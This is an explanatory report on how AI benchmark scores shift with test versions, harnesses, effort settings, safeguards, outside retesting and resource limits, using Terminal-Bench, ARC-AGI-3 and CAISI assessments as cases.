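Terminal-Bench already has a later version, 4.1, which its standard run command now specifies. Artificial Analysis was still using 4.0 on October 28, when it published *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026). On November 17, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot Fusion, a coding system that chooses between the two companies' models for each task, had joined the public leaderboard for 4.1. Copilot Fusion leads on that version with 71.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an archived results page that also lists newer tests.

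### How far a new version moves the scores

Even repairing a test can change how models rank. When version 2.1 came out, the maintainers compared 14 combinations of model and harness on the old and new versions. Twelve scored higher on the new version and two scored slightly lower, with an average gain of 4.8 points. The four combinations below show how uneven the changes were.

| Model and harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
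|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 76.0% | 77.3% | +1.3 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 73.3% | 79.1% | +5.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 points |

On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored higher in the maintainers' harness, Terminus 2, than in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. On version 2.1, it scored more than six points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. GPT-5.3-Codex also overtook GPT-5.4 on version 2.1, although that lead is small enough to be chance.

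The 12.1-point gain is too large to be due to chance, because most scores on the 2.1 leaderboard have margins of two or three points. If the whole gain came from the 28 repaired tasks, Opus 4.6's success rate on those tasks rose by about 38 percentage points. Across all 14 combinations, the average gain was 7.1 points in the vendors' own harnesses and 2.5 points in Terminus 2. The faults in version 2.0 therefore seem to have lowered scores more in the vendors' harnesses than in Terminus 2, and a vendor that reported a higher score on 2.1 than outsiders found on 2.0 was not necessarily exaggerating.

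The move to version 3.0 had a much larger effect. Terminal-Bench published scores for six models on both 2.1 and 3.0, and Snorkel AI lists the same six on 4.0.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
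| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

No fixed formula converts a score on one version into a score on another. Between versions 2.1 and 3.0, Fable 5 lost 50 points and Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, lost 61.5. Grok 4.5 ranked second of the six on 2.1, fourth on 3.0 and tied for last with Sonnet 5 on 4.0. Its drop between 3.0 and 4.0 may instead be due to a change of harness, from Cursor to Grok Build.

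Its successor, Grok 4.6, scored 20.3% on version 4.0, almost eight points higher than Grok 4.5 on the same version. Comparing that score with Grok 4.5's 79.3% on version 2.1 would wrongly suggest a large decline.

The leader among the early-summer models changed between versions 3.0 and 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8% on version 3.0, but Fable 5 led by 44.5% to 37.3% on version 4.0. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have cited an official leaderboard with its own model ahead.

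Removing tasks can't explain most of Fable 5's gain. Its score on version 3.0 was equivalent to solving 25 of the 74 tasks. If it had solved the two tasks that were too easy and failed the other six that the maintainers removed, it would have solved 23 of the remaining 66, or 34.8%, only one point more than before. The rest of the gain must have come from the repaired tasks, the new resource limits, other differences between the runs or chance. The maintainers changed several things at once, so the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

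### Saturation

Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1, 12.7 on version 3.0 and 20.9 on version 4.0. The models were the same each time, but version 2.1 left much less room for their scores to differ.

A test becomes saturated as models improve, because all models can solve more of the tasks and their scores bunch together. If two models both solve 70 of 89 tasks every time, only the other 19 can separate them, and some of those may be too hard for either. In September 2026, the top five entries on Harbor's official *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard scored between 85.8% and 87.4%. That 1.6-point range is smaller than the 1.8-point margin of error on the first entry alone.

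Independent testers also found top scores close together. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the top three models on October 1 were within two points of each other. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 holds the first two places, with 91.4% at maximum effort and 91.0% at the next setting down. Differences this small give a customer little basis for choosing a model or an effort setting.

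A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. Vals AI closed its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* to new models as saturated in June 2026, when the highest score was 73.2%. Every model had failed several tasks in version 2.0 until the maintainers repaired them, so part of the missing 27 points was unattainable for any model.

Correcting this bunching accounts for only part of the wider gaps on later versions. Version 3.0 has different kinds of tasks, and Fable 5 may be better than Opus 4.8 at the new ones. Effort settings also changed. On version 2.1, Opus 4.8 ran at "high" effort and Fable 5 at the higher "xhigh", while both ran at "max" on version 4.0.

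A harder test also makes weak models difficult to compare. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5.1% on version 3.0, which leaves little room for weaker models to score lower. Version 2.1 may be better for comparing small, cheap models, even though it no longer separates the best ones.

### When old results need a new run

With version 4.0, the maintainers adopted a numbering rule. Each version number has three parts, as in 4.0.0, and the part that changes determines which earlier results users can keep.

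| Part that changes | What has changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | The agent's working conditions: tasks, instructions, data, tools, time or computing power | Rerun the models |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grading, for example an overly strict test script or a loophole | Regrade the saved work |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that don't affect results | Reuse the scores |

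Since version 3.0, the system has saved the files that an agent produces, which makes regrading possible. If a test script wrongly rejected a valid database file, the maintainers can correct the script and run it on the saved file without paying for the model to repeat the task.

Under this rule, the update to version 3.0 had to be numbered 4.0 because it changed the task set and the resource limits. The maintainers acknowledge that this may confuse people who expect a new whole number to mean a sequel.

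Older version numbers didn't follow this rule. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resources, so today it would get a new first number, and regrading a 2.0 run can't produce a 2.1 score. The change from 4.0 to 4.1 should be much smaller. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 64.8% to 65.8%, a difference of about three of its 330 trials. If the maintainers regraded the same trials, the whole difference comes from the grading.

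Readers can't tell from the rule how much scores will move, because a change in the first number of the version could affect one task or replace them all. They also can't apply the rule when a launch table lists "Terminal-Bench" without a version number.

### Missing models, older models and lower effort

Two scores from the same version of a test can still make a poor comparison if one of the models is out of date. Vals AI has stopped running version 2.1 on new models, so its ranking omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, both from November. Opus 5.5 remains first in that ranking because testing stopped. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* relied on the version 2.0 leaderboard even after version 2.1 replaced it.

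GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is first with 87.4% on the official 2.1 leaderboard that Snorkel AI archived. Google's newest entry is Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, which scored 65.8% in Google's own harness. The 22-point gap is therefore between models released more than six months apart. Anthropic's newest entry is Claude Sonnet 5 from June 30, although the company released Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 two days before Astra.

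A few months can make a large difference. These models all ran on Terminal-Bench 4.0, each series in its own company's harness:

| Series | Spring or early summer | Midsummer | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 23.6% (4.8, May) | 53.9% (5, July) | 64.8% (5.5) |
| Grok | 12.4% (4.5, July) | 20.3% (4.6, August) | 37.6% (4.7) |

A table in late September that still listed Opus 4.8 would have understated the score of Anthropic's best Opus model by 41 points, more than the difference between Astra's scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0. How recent a rival's model is can therefore matter more than the version of the test.

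Lower effort settings are harder to spot. An earlier copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard has an effort column, which shows that the ranking mixes "high", "xhigh" and "max" runs. Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% at "high", while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 78.4% at "max". Without that column, the two models would seem to have scored about the same at the same effort setting.

The score that OpenAI used for Opus 4.8 when it launched GPT-5.6 in June was also 78.9%, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). Anthropic had reported 82.7% for the model with a different harness. OpenAI's Terra scored 82.5%, which is 3.6 points above the first figure and 0.2 points below the second. The leaderboard dates its "high" run to July 9, after OpenAI's launch, so the matching scores don't prove that OpenAI chose a low-effort result. Still, the outcome of a close comparison can depend on which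 published score a vendor picks for its rival.

### Changes behind the same name

A company can update a model without renaming it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, has an August version, so a score for "V4 Pro" could belong to that version or an earlier one. Alibaba avoids this ambiguity by including the release date, September 2, in the name Qwen3.8-Max-0902.

The harness can change too. Terminal-Bench's standard run command specifies version 4.1.0 of the tasks but no version of Claude Code, so the same command may run different software a month later. Epoch AI also warns that some harnesses adjust a model's reasoning effort during a run, in ways outside testers cannot see or correct.

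Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores show how difficult it is to trace such changes. In the comparison of versions 2.0 and 2.1, the model scored 70.7% on version 2.1 in the Terminus 2 harness. The archived leaderboard lists 65.6%, with a margin of 3.2 points, for the same model, harness and version. Snorkel AI publishes both figures without explaining the difference. The maintainers may have repeated the run or rejected some trials, or the model, harness or tasks may have changed. OpenAI's table in June used 70.7%, the score more favourable to its rival.

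A smaller change could go unnoticed. The typical margin on version 4.0 is about three points, so a single new run can't distinguish a one-point improvement in a model from chance.

### The case for changing the test

Each new version interrupts the record of progress. The oldest model on the 4.0 leaderboard is Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and GPT-5.5, which was among the leaders on version 2.1, is missing. Rerunning old models is expensive. The 22 entries with a listed price on the October leaderboard cost about $80,000 in total, and a change to the first number of the version in principle requires rerunning all of them.

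A benchmark can change even if its maintainers leave it alone. Nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed because they relied on outside software or websites, even though the maintainers had kept the container images unchanged. Two identical runs months apart could therefore have tested different things. Keeping a test fixed also gives its tasks more time to leak into training data. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later, citing contamination and faulty tests in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

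Updates also involve judgements that can favour some models over others. On version 3.0, a model got no credit for a task it refused. The maintainers removed two tasks that models had refused, which helps cautious models. That makes sense for a test of skill, but a customer who needs that kind of work done might prefer that refusals still count against a model. Removing tasks that every new model solves lowers the score of every model that solved them, even though the models' abilities have not changed.

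Running some older models on each new version makes results from different versions easier to compare. The maintainers did this with 14 combinations for version 2.1 and six models for version 3.0, and seven of the eight models in the 3.0 announcement also have scores on 4.0. Readers can use these overlaps to check whether a new model has beaten an old one on the same tasks, but not to convert scores from one version to another. Merrill and Shaw's announcement of version 2.0 included no overlap with version 1.0, so readers can't use it to directly compare Claude Opus 4's 43.2% from May 2025 with later scores.

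## Repeat tests: the same model scored by its vendor and by outsiders

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra twice on the same unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize published both scores on the day OpenAI released Astra.

A repeat test is the most direct check on a vendor-reported score, because someone else runs the same model on the same version of the test. If the two scores agree, the vendor probably reported its result honestly. A difference could come from exaggeration by the vendor, but also from the harness, the effort setting, chance or a mistake by the outside tester. In Astra's case, one outside tester produced both scores, so exaggeration by the vendor can't explain the gap.

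### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

An ARC-AGI-3 game has many turns. At each turn, the harness sends the model the current state of the game, and the model replies with an action. Before replying, Astra works through the problem in reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to users.

The standard harness doesn't carry this hidden reasoning over to the next turn, so Astra keeps only the notes it writes. Its notes were very compact, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves.

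The adapter uses two features of OpenAI's API. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning across requests, and the other, called compaction, condenses the older parts of a long conversation so that the model can continue. ARC Prize can verify the score, but it cannot check what the model retained from earlier requests because it cannot read the preserved reasoning.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Adapter |
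|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly matters with the adapter. Even at "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. Without the adapter, effort matters a great deal, but more effort doesn't always raise the score. "None" scored twice as high as "low", though some of that gap may be chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once. The adapter also saved money. The 99.9% run with it cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run without it cost $26,098.

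OpenAI says in its footnote that the two settings "better match real-world performance" and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% score came from "high" effort. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter's score at maximum effort. Choosing high over maximum effort therefore added 1.3 points, compared with about 36 from choosing the adapter.

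OpenAI's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, both from the standard harness. Sol ran at "max" effort and Opus 5 at "high", according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is eight times Sol's score and twice Opus 5's. In OpenAI's table, Astra's score is nearly 13 times Sol's and more than three times Opus 5's.

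OpenAI had already tested Sol with the same two settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to the technology site Noqta. The public and semi-private games differ in difficulty, so 38.3% isn't strictly comparable with Astra's 99.9%, but it is a better guide than 7.8% to Sol's ability with those settings.

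The July post also has a reasonable argument that the standard harness understates OpenAI's models. Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, so its low score on simple puzzle games was surprising. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Any developer can switch these settings on, and a customer building a product on Sol or Astra would have good reason to, so the standard harness is an unrealistic test for that customer.

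ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also has evidence that a harness can inflate a score. Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's own testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness built around particular public games. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, therefore rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to all users, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

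By that standard, 99.9% is a legitimate score, and the problem with OpenAI's table is the comparison. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. Which result matters more depends on whether a reader wants to know about the model alone or the model with its vendor's software.

The gap was still there in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had already scored close to 100% with the adapter, so only the standard harness still separates the two models.

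### Vendors, maintainers and Vals AI on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Google's launch table ranked Gemini 3.8 Flash first on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89.4% (Vellum, *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*). Google's developer guide gave 90.8% for the same model and test, according to *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Laurent's 2026 report for the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Vals AI ran the model itself and got 81.3%.

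Vals AI also tested the two models that Google listed just behind its own:

| Model | Google's launch table | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4% | 81.3% | −8.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 84.6% | −4.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 85.8% | −3.0 points |

All three models scored lower at Vals AI, so much of the gap probably comes from its set-up, which uses the Terminus 2 harness for nearly every model. But Gemini lost the most and fell from first to third. Its lead had been only 0.3 points, and a lead that small can easily disappear when someone else runs the test.

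Chance could account for part of the remaining gap of four or five points. Vals AI's percentages are consistent with three trials of each of the 89 tasks, which would give a somewhat larger margin of error than the official leaderboard's five trials per task. A default effort setting seems an unlikely cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash runs at medium effort by default, and Vals AI's results table doesn't list effort settings, but Gemini used 3.7 million tokens per task, more than any other model in the table.

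Google and Vals AI both found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than its predecessor, 3.7 Flash, but Google reported a larger gain. Its developer guide shows an increase of 9.2 points, from 81.6% to 90.8%, while Vals AI measured an increase of 3.7 points.

Other models have scores from their vendors, Terminal-Bench's maintainers and Vals AI. The leaderboard figures below come from the maintainers' runs in May and June 2026.

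| Model | Vendor's figure | Leaderboard, vendor's harness | Leaderboard, Terminus 2 | Vals AI, Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.1% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | 74.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 83.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 is 1.2 points above the maintainers' result in Claude Code, within that result's margin of 2.0 points. Its figure for Opus 4.8 is 3.8 points above the leaderboard score, which is outside the margin of 2.5 points. Neither comparison is an exact repeat, because Anthropic used a third harness, mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic says it switched from Terminus 2 because, at "xhigh" effort, Terminus 2 ran out of time on 2.7 times as many trials.

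The two outside testers also get similar scores when they use the same neutral harness, Terminus 2. Scores from Vals AI and the maintainers differed by 0.1 points for Fable 5, 1.8 for GPT-5.5 and 2.7 for Opus 4.8.

The leaderboard's and Vals AI's scores differ much more when the models run in the vendors' own harnesses. Vals AI measured 69.7% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, nine points below the leaderboard, and 57.3% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, 26 points below. The GPT-5.5 gap is far larger than the one between Google and Vals AI, even though both GPT-5.5 scores come from outsiders. Vals AI doesn't explain the low result. Its Codex run took an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per task, less than half as long as its run in Terminus 2, so it may have used a lower effort setting or stopped early. If OpenAI had published 83.4% and Vals AI's Codex run had been the only check, OpenAI would have looked dishonest,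 even though the leaderboard maintainers' own run supports that number.

Anthropic also repeated a test of a competitor's model, GPT-5.5. Harbor had measured 81% with mini-SWE-agent at "xhigh" effort, and Anthropic got 83% with the same configuration. In its summary table, Anthropic reported the leaderboard's 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the highest of the three scores, though a lower one would have made its rival look weaker.

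On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and the official leaderboard lists 58.2%. With 330 trials, these scores correspond to 191 and 192 successes. OpenAI doesn't describe its run, so the two results may not be fully independent, but the score in the launch table is not inflated.

In a much older and better-known case, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

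### Claude Fable 5 and its stand-in

Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests. Fable 5 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Claude Mythos 5, which scored 88.0%. The difference comes from Fable 5's safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of hacking, sensitive biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, and Opus 4.8 answers any request they flag.

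In Anthropic's test, this happened in 93 of the 445 trials (20.9%), and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. The 3.7-point difference between the two scores amounts to about 16 successful trials. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the trials it finished alone, the switch turned roughly one in six flagged trials from a success into a failure.

The classifiers' effect on scores varies by test. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Anthropic gave no score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, because the classifiers block that kind of task.

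Everyday work triggers the stand-in less often than Terminal-Bench, which includes tasks on security vulnerabilities that set off the classifiers. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. For most customers, 88.0% may therefore be the better guide to how Fable 5 will do on tasks like these, even though they can't buy Mythos 5. A security engineer might see a success rate below 84.3%.

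The switch made outside testing harder. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who looked only at the answers would credit Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done. Most testers used Anthropic's API, where Fable 5 simply refused, so they had to decide whether to pass the task to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

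Vals AI published Fable 5's results under two rules for refused questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered its score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reports scores with and without the roughly 35% of tasks affected by the safeguards. On the unaffected tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 either way, so the safeguards don't fully explain its second place.

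When Fable 5 refused a question, Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer it and reported the blended score. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions, and the blended score was 53%. Anthropic reports 57.8% for Fable 5 without tools. The refusals can't account for all of the difference, because Anthropic's score also includes the effect of the safeguards. Time limits may contribute. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that outsiders can't reproduce its no-tools results through the public interface, because some questions take longer than the interface's one-hour limit.

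ARC Prize at first declined to test Fable 5 because it bans keeping its test data, and Anthropic required all users to let it keep their requests for 30 days to detect attacks on the safeguards. The two presumably resolved this later, since ARC Prize now lists a score for Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2.

### The same scores, a different conclusion

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

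CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced the company's result on GPQA Diamond to check that its own set-up worked. It did not find that DeepSeek had misreported its scores. The two disagreed because CAISI included other tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 5 points |
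| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 14 points |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | 16 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46% | 63% | 17 points |

DeepSeek's report did not feature the last three tests, on which its model was furthest behind. CAISI had committed to its list before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. Two of the three, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, are unpublished, so contamination is one possible reason for the pattern. Another is that DeepSeek chose to report the tests on which its model did well.

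CAISI combined the tests using item response theory, a method from exam research. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 has 999 points and V4 Pro has 800, so Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds.

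The eight-month estimate also depends on CAISI's choices. It gave equal weight to five fields, including hacking, and a customer who needs a model for mathematics would see a much smaller gap. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token limits. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

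CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result in July. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest coding model with downloadable weights. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%.

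CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An outsider who used a different prompt could have wrongly concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated its scores.

### The ARC Prize Verified programme

ARC Prize (2025) started its Verified programme in November 2025, after companies began quoting ARC-AGI scores in product launches and fundraising. It argued that readers can't compare self-reported scores directly because the tasks, prompts and many other details differ. A vendor may display a badge beside a verified score.

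Unverified scores for the public ARC-AGI-3 games on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* range from 5.2% to 100%. Many of the systems listed write their own programs to model each game.

ARC Prize's testing policy protects against bias in several ways. Staff and board members must disclose shares in an AI company, advisory roles and pending job offers, and must stay out of decisions about that company. The foundation publishes its testing code, and for ARC-AGI-3 it also publishes replays, so anyone can watch the moves behind Astra's scores. If a company targets the hidden tasks, ARC Prize can delete its results and ban it permanently.

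Outside supervision of ARC Prize is more limited than its original announcement implied. In 2025, it said that a panel of academics would "audit and validate" its methods. Its current policy describes a high-level review by three professors, who do not check individual results.

All 12 of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than the policy's limit of $10,000. At list prices, they total about $358,500. ARC Prize may have paid much less, because it accepts free computing credits from AI companies.

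### Who pays outside testers and what they can see

Five AI companies became donors to ARC Prize when it launched the Verified programme. The foundation says donations give donors no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. Its treatment of Astra is consistent with that. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praised Astra in OpenAI's launch post as "the best model we've ever tested". But on the same day, the foundation published the 62.7% that OpenAI had left out and said it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence.

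The AI companies that gave grants to Terminal-Bench don't seem to have gotten good scores in return either. SpaceX AI was one of the funders, and its Grok 4.5 got 12.4% on version 4.0, one of the lowest results. The grants could still affect which models the maintainers can afford to test.

Vendors can also influence a test by supplying expertise. Terminal-Bench set version 4.0's limits on time and computing power with a method published by Anthropic, whose models compete on the benchmark, and the person who devised the method ran the experiments. The new limits give every model eight hours per task, so that slow models rarely run out of time. The change is sensible, and the data are public.

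Outside testers can overcome a lack of money more easily than a lack of access. They can download DeepSeek's or Z.ai's models and run them on their own computers, as CAISI did. For most American models, they depend on the access the vendor provides. CAISI received versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so it avoided many refusals of the kind other testers encountered with Fable 5. Its scores are therefore closer to the models' full ability, but the public can't reproduce them.

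OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually extensive access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers never see. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication.

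## Controlled experiments: how much the test set-up and chance move a score

A repeat test usually changes several things at once, so it rarely shows why two scores differ. In a controlled experiment, the tester keeps the model and tasks the same and changes one condition. This shows how far a score can move without any change in the model, and so which gaps between a vendor's score and an outsider's need no further explanation.

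### Memory and processing power

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the containers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the two systems limited memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task its recommended amounts of both but shut a container down the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a trial that was going well. The leaderboard ran on a service that tolerated such spikes.

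Anthropic then tested one Claude model on the same tasks with the same harness under six limits, ranging from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amounts | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amounts | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, which could be chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

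Up to three times the recommended amounts, extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The infrastructure error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain less than half the gain. The rest came from approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

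One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore determines which approaches can succeed. Extra resources make the test more reliable up to about three times the recommended amounts, and easier beyond that.

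The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, probably because its tasks need less memory. When Anthropic gave the model up to five times the usual memory on 227 of these software repair tasks, with ten attempts at each, the score rose by 1.54 points. Other Claude models also scored higher with more resources, by different amounts. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

A vendor could gain up to six points on a rival from this effect by running its own model without resource limits and copying the rival's score from a strict set-up. None of these experiments shows that a vendor has done so. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had guaranteed the recommended resources and set the ceiling at three times that level. Its experiment had found no clear gain up to that ceiling. For the official leaderboard, Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* prohibits custom time limits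 and resource settings.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this. A vendor can avoid the problem by reserving computers for its tests, but outside testers usually can't, so their scores may be lower for reasons unrelated to the vendor's conduct or the model's ability.

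### Time limits and the gap between Codex and Terminus 2

Some harness experiments have found much larger effects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both OpenAI's Codex harness and the benchmark maintainers' Terminus 2. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points lower. In an earlier abstract of the study, Buchanan, Linderman and Re put the largest drop at 29.9 points.

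A gap that size could mean that Codex helps the models solve problems they otherwise couldn't. To test this, Buchanan and colleagues repeated the test with up to 32 times the usual time limit. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to five points for GPT-5.4 mini. The models could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus 2, but they often ran out of time. An agent that needs 40 minutes for a task with a 30-minute limit usually scores zero, the same as an agent that couldn't solve the task at all.

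More than half of all failed trials in the study ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code. Of all the trials that ran out of time, 11.8% still passed.

Time limits lower the scores of slow models most. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) analysed 10,947 trials from that version's leaderboard. Successful trials took seven minutes on average. With the Terminus 2 agent, MiniMax M2.5 reached the time limit in 179 of its 445 trials, compared with 81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

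Buchanan and colleagues found that small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks as the time limit rose but levelled off below the stronger models. GLM 5.1 solved many tasks quickly, while GPT-5.4 needed more time to reach its full score, so a longer limit helps GPT-5.4 catch up.

A vendor isn't exaggerating when it reports a score from its own fast harness, since customers who use that harness get the speed too. But the score is a poor measure of how much more capable the model is than a rival tested in a slower harness. The score gap between harnesses varies by model, and for GPT-5.5 it was only about five points on the official leaderboard.

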